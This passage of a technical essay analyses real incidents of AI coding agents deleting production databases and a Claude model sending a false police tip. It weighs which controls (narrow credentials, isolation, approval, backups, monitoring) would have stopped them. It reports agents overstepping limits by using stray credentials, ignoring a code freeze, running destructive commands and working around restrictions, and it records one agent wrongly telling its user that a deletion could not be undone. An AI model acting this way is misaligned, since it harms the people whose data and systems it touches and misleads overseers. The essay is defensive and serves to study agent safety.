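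### Asking the agent why

If someone asks an agent after an incident why it acted as it did, the answer is weak evidence. Mythos 5's direct answers about whether an attack would harm real people, for example, often didn't match what it did. A model asked later generates a new answer from whatever is in its context, which may no longer include the log line that mattered. If a planted note is still there, the agent may cite it as advice from the platform team.

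Reasoning that the harness saved before the action is better evidence than an explanation written afterward, because the agent can't revise it to fit the outcome. It may still leave out what influenced the choice. Mishra and Sharad treat labels supplied by the agent as untrusted hints, and an investigator can treat the agent's explanations the same way. If the agent says it restarted checkout because memory ran out, the pod's recorded status can confirm that memory ran out, but not that this was why the agent restarted it.

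### Attribution, detection and recovery

Logs are best at attribution, which means tracing an action to whoever was responsible for it. The API server can reliably connect a request to an account, and a gateway can extend the link to a person. But Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 28% of respondents said they could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. They suggest that accountability is therefore absent in about three quarters of deployments, but some of the other 72% may be able to trace actions in some of their environments. A signature is also limited as proof, because it can show that Dana's key approved "fix checkout" but not that she intended the particular change the agent made.

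Detecting a harmful change in time to stop it is much harder. The API server records a completed change only after making it, and by default may wait up to 30 seconds before sending a batch of records to an outside service. By then, a single request that scales checkout to zero has taken effect. Logs can still help stop slower damage, such as a loop of restarts or forty Deployments shrinking one after another. To stop the agent in such cases, Podala Narasimha recommends a rehearsed kill switch that revokes its identity, shuts down its pods, cuts off its network and ends its gateway sessions.

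The record helps with recovery only if it shows what was there before. A patch that sets 512Mi doesn't show the old limit, but the harness's patch first tests for 256Mi, so its record contains both values. GitOps is better still, because the team can restore any earlier version from the repository. An audit log can't restore a deleted database; the team needs a backup for that. After a leak, the log can help show which passwords to change. If the agent read one Secret by name, the record identifies it. If it listed all the Secrets in staging, the metadata doesn't show which ones it received, so the team has to replace every password stored there.

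## What do incident reports show, and which controls would have stopped the damage?

In the best-documented incidents, no attacker was involved, and agents did damage using access that worked as its owner had set it up. A narrower credential would have prevented all three of the database deletions described here, but not the false tip that a Claude model sent to the police, because anyone can fill in the tip form. None of the reports describes an agent using the Kubernetes API, so they are better evidence about least privilege in general than about any particular Kubernetes feature. They also cover only a few dramatic cases, so they can't show how often agents cause harm.

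### PocketOS: a token made for domain names

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment. Founder Jer Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. It searched for an API token, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, and its backups seemed to be gone too.

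Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domain names. He writes that Railway did not warn him that the token could also delete storage.

The deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane published his account the next day and wrote that the deletion happened "yesterday afternoon", and the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. But Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, calls Sunday the day after the incident, which would put the deletion on Saturday.

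The first reports also made the loss look permanent. Crane initially had to restore a three-month-old backup, and spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails while renters arrived to collect their cars. Railway then recovered the missing data. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer is back "with all their data". Crane confirmed the recovery, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes it as apparently complete. Crane and Railway both say the restore took 30 minutes, counting from when Crane reached Railway's chief executive. But Crane's customers had been without their recent data since Friday afternoon, and he didn't announce the recovery until Sunday.

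Crane and Railway still disagree about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token is "effectively root" and can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a workspace, a project or a single environment, but concedes that the token-creation flow didn't make it clear which one to pick and made it easy to grant too much access. Neither account is quite complete. The narrower tokens restrict where a token works, and only the separate sign-in system for third-party apps has permissions for particular actions. If the domain names belonged to the production project, a project token for managing them might still have been able to delete that project's storage.

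Crane also published the agent's explanation, which he calls a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. Explanations that a model produces afterwards are weak evidence of why it acted. The safety rule it quoted is more informative, because it forbids destructive git commands and doesn't mention storage. Even a rule that covered storage would have been text in a prompt, which the agent could ignore.

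### Replit: a freeze that existed only as an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a company that hosts and runs its users' code, and posting about the project on X. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that nothing should change without his permission, but the agent deleted the app's live data. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

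The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't undo the deletion. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. A team that trusted the agent's claim might have given up on data it could have restored.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't dispute the main facts. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data and that this should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making any. Replit's own setup had given the agent a path to the live database, so unlike Cursor, it didn't need to find a stray credential. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation.

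### DataTalks.Club: a deletion the owner watched

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, whose course platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. On 26 February 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, which he wrote as alexeyondata, is the most detailed account of any of these incidents, and in it he blames himself.

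Grigorev used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud resources from configuration files. Terraform keeps a list of the resources it manages in a state file. The platform disappeared in five steps:

1. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, Grigorev added the new website to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform. Claude advised him to keep them separate.
2. He had a new computer without the state file, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and started to create it again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command.
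3. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file from his previous computer and gave it to the agent in an archive, for comparison.
4. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the whole course platform. Grigorev didn't notice.
5. The agent announced that it couldn't finish the job its current way and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue.

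The command deleted the database, the network, the servers and the automatic snapshots. AWS's support team found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his own console and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. He had bought a faster support plan, which adds about 10% to his AWS bill.

Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on the new laptop, but the agent also contributed by swapping the state files. If it had kept the new state file, `terraform destroy` would have removed only the duplicates, because that file had no record of the platform. A person who approved the command before the swap would therefore have been approving only the removal of the duplicates.

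### Amazon: a confirmed interruption and a disputed cause

The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let the agent make changes without oversight, and it had operator-level permissions with no mandatory peer review. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the story relies on four unnamed people and that AWS never published its internal report.

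Amazon confirms a smaller incident than the newspaper reported. It says a misconfigured role interrupted Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions. It also says that no customer contacted the company about the interruption, and calls the newspaper's report of a second incident "entirely false". CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes an AWS spokesperson who called the interruption user error and "not AI".

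Amazon's reply doesn't address whether Kiro chose to delete and recreate anything. A misconfigured role explains why a harmful change was possible, but not what made it. Amazon also responded by requiring peer review for production access, which suggests that it didn't think correcting the role was enough. Since the account of the agent's actions comes from anonymous sources, the case is useful mainly for Amazon's argument about who or what was at fault.

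### Anthropic: a false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several kinds of behaviour that Anthropic found in its own testing and daily work. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that its owner had restricted, and bypassed limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

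The best-documented case is from 18 July 2026. An automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember somebody who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the test prohibited logging in, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

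No detective saw the tip, because it was marked as spam in the website's records. The police learned of it on 7 October, when Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". Press reports put it at two months, but the police learned of the tip 81 days after it was submitted. Anthropic had its own record of the test all along, but nobody found the harmful entry in time.

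Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The suspension covers only evaluations, but Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the unintended actions also occurred in internal use.

### Which controls would have worked?

The marks in this table are judgements made in hindsight, on the assumption that each control was set up correctly. That assumption is generous because several of these incidents began with a setup mistake.

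| | Narrow credential | Content policy | Approval | Isolation | Separate backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Would | Might | Might | Would | Might |
| Replit | Would | Would | Would | Would | Might |
| DataTalks.Club | Would | Might | Might | Would | Might |
| False police tip | Would not | Might | Might | Would | Would not |

**Narrow credential.** If Crane's token had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused to delete the volume. Railway didn't offer such a token, so he couldn't have fixed this alone. A login that worked only on the development database would have kept Replit's agent out of the live one. For DataTalks.Club, a role limited to the new website's resources would have protected the course database, whatever the state file listed. But Grigorev would first have had to separate the two projects, which he had skipped to save money. The police form accepts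 tips from anyone, so there was no credential to narrow.

**Isolation** means giving the agent an environment with no route to the systems it might damage and no credentials for them. Cursor would have found no domain token in a container that held only the staging job's files. Replit's automatic separation of databases is also isolation. Grigorev is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production. If the agent had held credentials only for the new site's account, it couldn't have deleted anything in the old site's account. Anthropic could have run its test on saved copies of web pages.

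Isolation does so well partly because none of the four tasks needed access to what the agent damaged. The staging job didn't need production storage, and example tasks didn't need a real police form. But if Dana asks ops-agent to repair the production checkout, the agent needs access to the checkout and could break it, so isolation can protect only the other systems.

**Content policy.** One simple rule could have enforced the Replit freeze by refusing every write to the production database until Lemkin lifted it. The PocketOS deletion would have been harder to stop. The agent sent its request straight to Railway, so a rule at a gateway in front of its usual tools wouldn't have applied. The request also identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a rule would have had to look up the volume to tell staging from production. A simpler rule would have had to refuse all volume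 deletions.

Grigorev has since turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete a database until the setting is changed. He points out that a command can switch it off. An agent that has just changed methods because the first one didn't work might well try that next, so this control is marked "might". In an interview with Rootly, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argues that access boundaries matter more than trying to block every dangerous command. Software enforcing Anthropic's actual instructions for the test would have let the false tip through, since they didn't cover forms, but a rule that allowed only reading would have stopped it.

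**Approval.** Lemkin had ordered that nothing change, so any request to write to the live database would have looked wrong to him. Crane's case is less clear, because the agent apparently mistook the volume for a staging volume and would probably have described it that way in a request for approval. Crane wants deletions to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as typing the volume's name. That would have helped if the prompt had shown him that the volume was in production.

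Grigorev had a chance to refuse `terraform destroy` and didn't. Earlier that evening he had stopped another command because its list of resources made no sense, so he might have stopped this one too if he had seen a list of what it would delete, with the course database on it. Anyone who read the tip would have refused to send it. But a person reviewing random web tasks would approve many harmless forms before reaching it, and people in that position stop reading.

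Approval also fails if the harness doesn't enforce it. Cursor's Plan Mode is supposed to limit the agent to read-only work until the user approves a plan. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which Plan Mode had a bug, and an agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running, although the user had told it not to run anything.

**Separate backups.** A backup can't prevent a deletion or the outage that follows, so "might" here refers to lasting damage. Grigorev now has software restore the newest backup every night and check that the result is readable. This takes 20 to 30 minutes, so next time he should be able to recover the data in far less than a day. If Crane had had a recent copy that he could restore himself, he might have had the bookings back before the rental counters opened on Saturday. A backup can't recover the time a detective spends on a false tip.

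Backups have to be out of reach of the agent's credential. The request that deleted Grigorev's database also deleted its automatic snapshots. PocketOS recovered its data from copies that Railway kept offsite.

Both hosting companies have added a way to undo some deletions. Railway (2026) announced that volume deletions through its API now take effect after 48 hours, as they already did in its dashboard. At Replit, Palmer (2025) introduced a seven-day retention period for deleted databases. These delays are easy to provide and would have made PocketOS's weekend disruption much shorter. But they only cover the deletion of a whole volume or database. If an agent logs in and deletes every row, the database still exists and the delay doesn't apply.

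Similarly, in Kubernetes, deleting the object through which a program claims its storage can also delete the disk behind it, depending on a setting called the reclaim policy. A team can set the policy to keep the disk and leave permission to delete these objects out of ops-agent's role.

### Old access mistakes, or something new?

Amazon argues that its interruption was an ordinary access mistake, which could have happened "with any developer tool (AI powered or not)". Much in the other cases supports this. Keeping an unrestricted token in a file, giving a development environment access to live data and putting two projects in one Terraform setup were all bad practice before agents existed. A careless script could have deleted each of the three databases, and the remedies also predate agents. Of the three problems Grigorev lists, only relying too much on the agent involves AI. The other two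 are untested backups and missing deletion protection.

On the other reading, agents cause damage by using excess access that people had left alone. The PocketOS incident is the best evidence for this. Crane's token had been able to delete the database since he created it, but he used it for domain names. A deployment script would have stopped at the credential mismatch, but the agent looked for another way to finish, found the token and tried it.

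Anthropic calls this pattern, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given, "persistence". It says most of the behaviours it disclosed in October are forms of it. The DataTalks.Club agent also turned to its most destructive command just after reporting that it couldn't continue with its first method. Abdelwahab similarly observes that a person who notices a mistake usually stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going.

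Everyone who explains these incidents has something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro, so it benefits if people blame a misconfigured role. Railway benefits if people blame the agent or the customer's choice of token. Crane had angry customers and was consulting lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway. Grigorev's account is more credible because it goes against his own interest.

For the most part, excess access explains why the damage was so large, and persistence explains why it happened when it did. Of the three deletions, only the one at PocketOS clearly involved an agent finding access that nobody had meant it to use. Replit's agent got its access from the platform, and Grigorev gave his agent both the credentials and the state file.

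One case is enough to affect what a team cleans up first. The risk from a forgotten permission is roughly the chance that somebody uses it times the damage that would result. People rarely use permissions they've forgotten about, so that chance may have been close to zero for years. An agent that searches for credentials when it gets stuck raises the chance, even though the permission hasn't changed. The team should therefore search everything the agent can read for old tokens before ops-agent starts work. Amazon is right that the mistake is an old one, but it is more dangerous with an agent around.

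### The cases nobody publishes

These incidents are public because they were dramatic or because a company chose to disclose them. Leib reports that Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had lost a volume through the same Railway API call. In the only reply to the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee said that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The thread does not show whether an agent sent the request. Railway changed the API after the PocketOS deletion, which made the news.

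Near misses are even harder to find. Grigorev stopped Terraform from duplicating his infrastructure, but we know about it only because a disaster followed an hour later. If he had also stopped `terraform destroy`, he probably wouldn't have written anything.

This distorts the table as well as the count. When a narrow credential stops an agent, the agent gets an error message and nobody writes about it. The published deletions therefore come almost entirely from places where a control was missing, and they can't show how often controls fail where teams have them. Deletions are also easy to notice because the service goes down, whereas nobody may find out if an agent copies customers' addresses into a ticket. None of the four cases in the table involved planted instructions, but that is poor evidence that such attacks are rare. In AgentS4D, agents usually finished the user's task even when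 hostile text had misled them, so users may not notice an attack.

Nobody knows how much work agents do with production access, either. Let N be the number of sessions in a year in which an agent could have done serious damage, p the chance that it does, and q the chance that somebody then publishes the incident. The expected number of published cases is N × p × q. Suppose the press reports three deletions in a year. With a million sessions and one case in ten published, p is 0.003%. With 100,000 sessions and one case in a thousand published, it is 3%. I made up both sets of numbers, but the public record doesn't rule out either.

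*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closest to a real count, but the incident rate depends heavily on which transcripts are searched. It examines four occasions on which Claude models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, or one in 47,000, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found the same four and nothing else as serious, or about one in 120 million.

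The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, but the models behaved no better. Many of the extra transcripts probably gave the models no way to reach the internet. The wider search also looked for incidents of similar or worse severity, and Anthropic considers the actions it disclosed in October much less severe. UnderSpecBench has a proper denominator for its overstep rate, though its tasks were artificial.

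A team can count its own cases more reliably than the press can. Its audit log records every request from ops-agent that the API server refused, as well as the total number of requests, and the harness log shows which task each request came from. The team could use a month of these logs to work out how often its agent requests access it shouldn't have, including the times when nothing broke.
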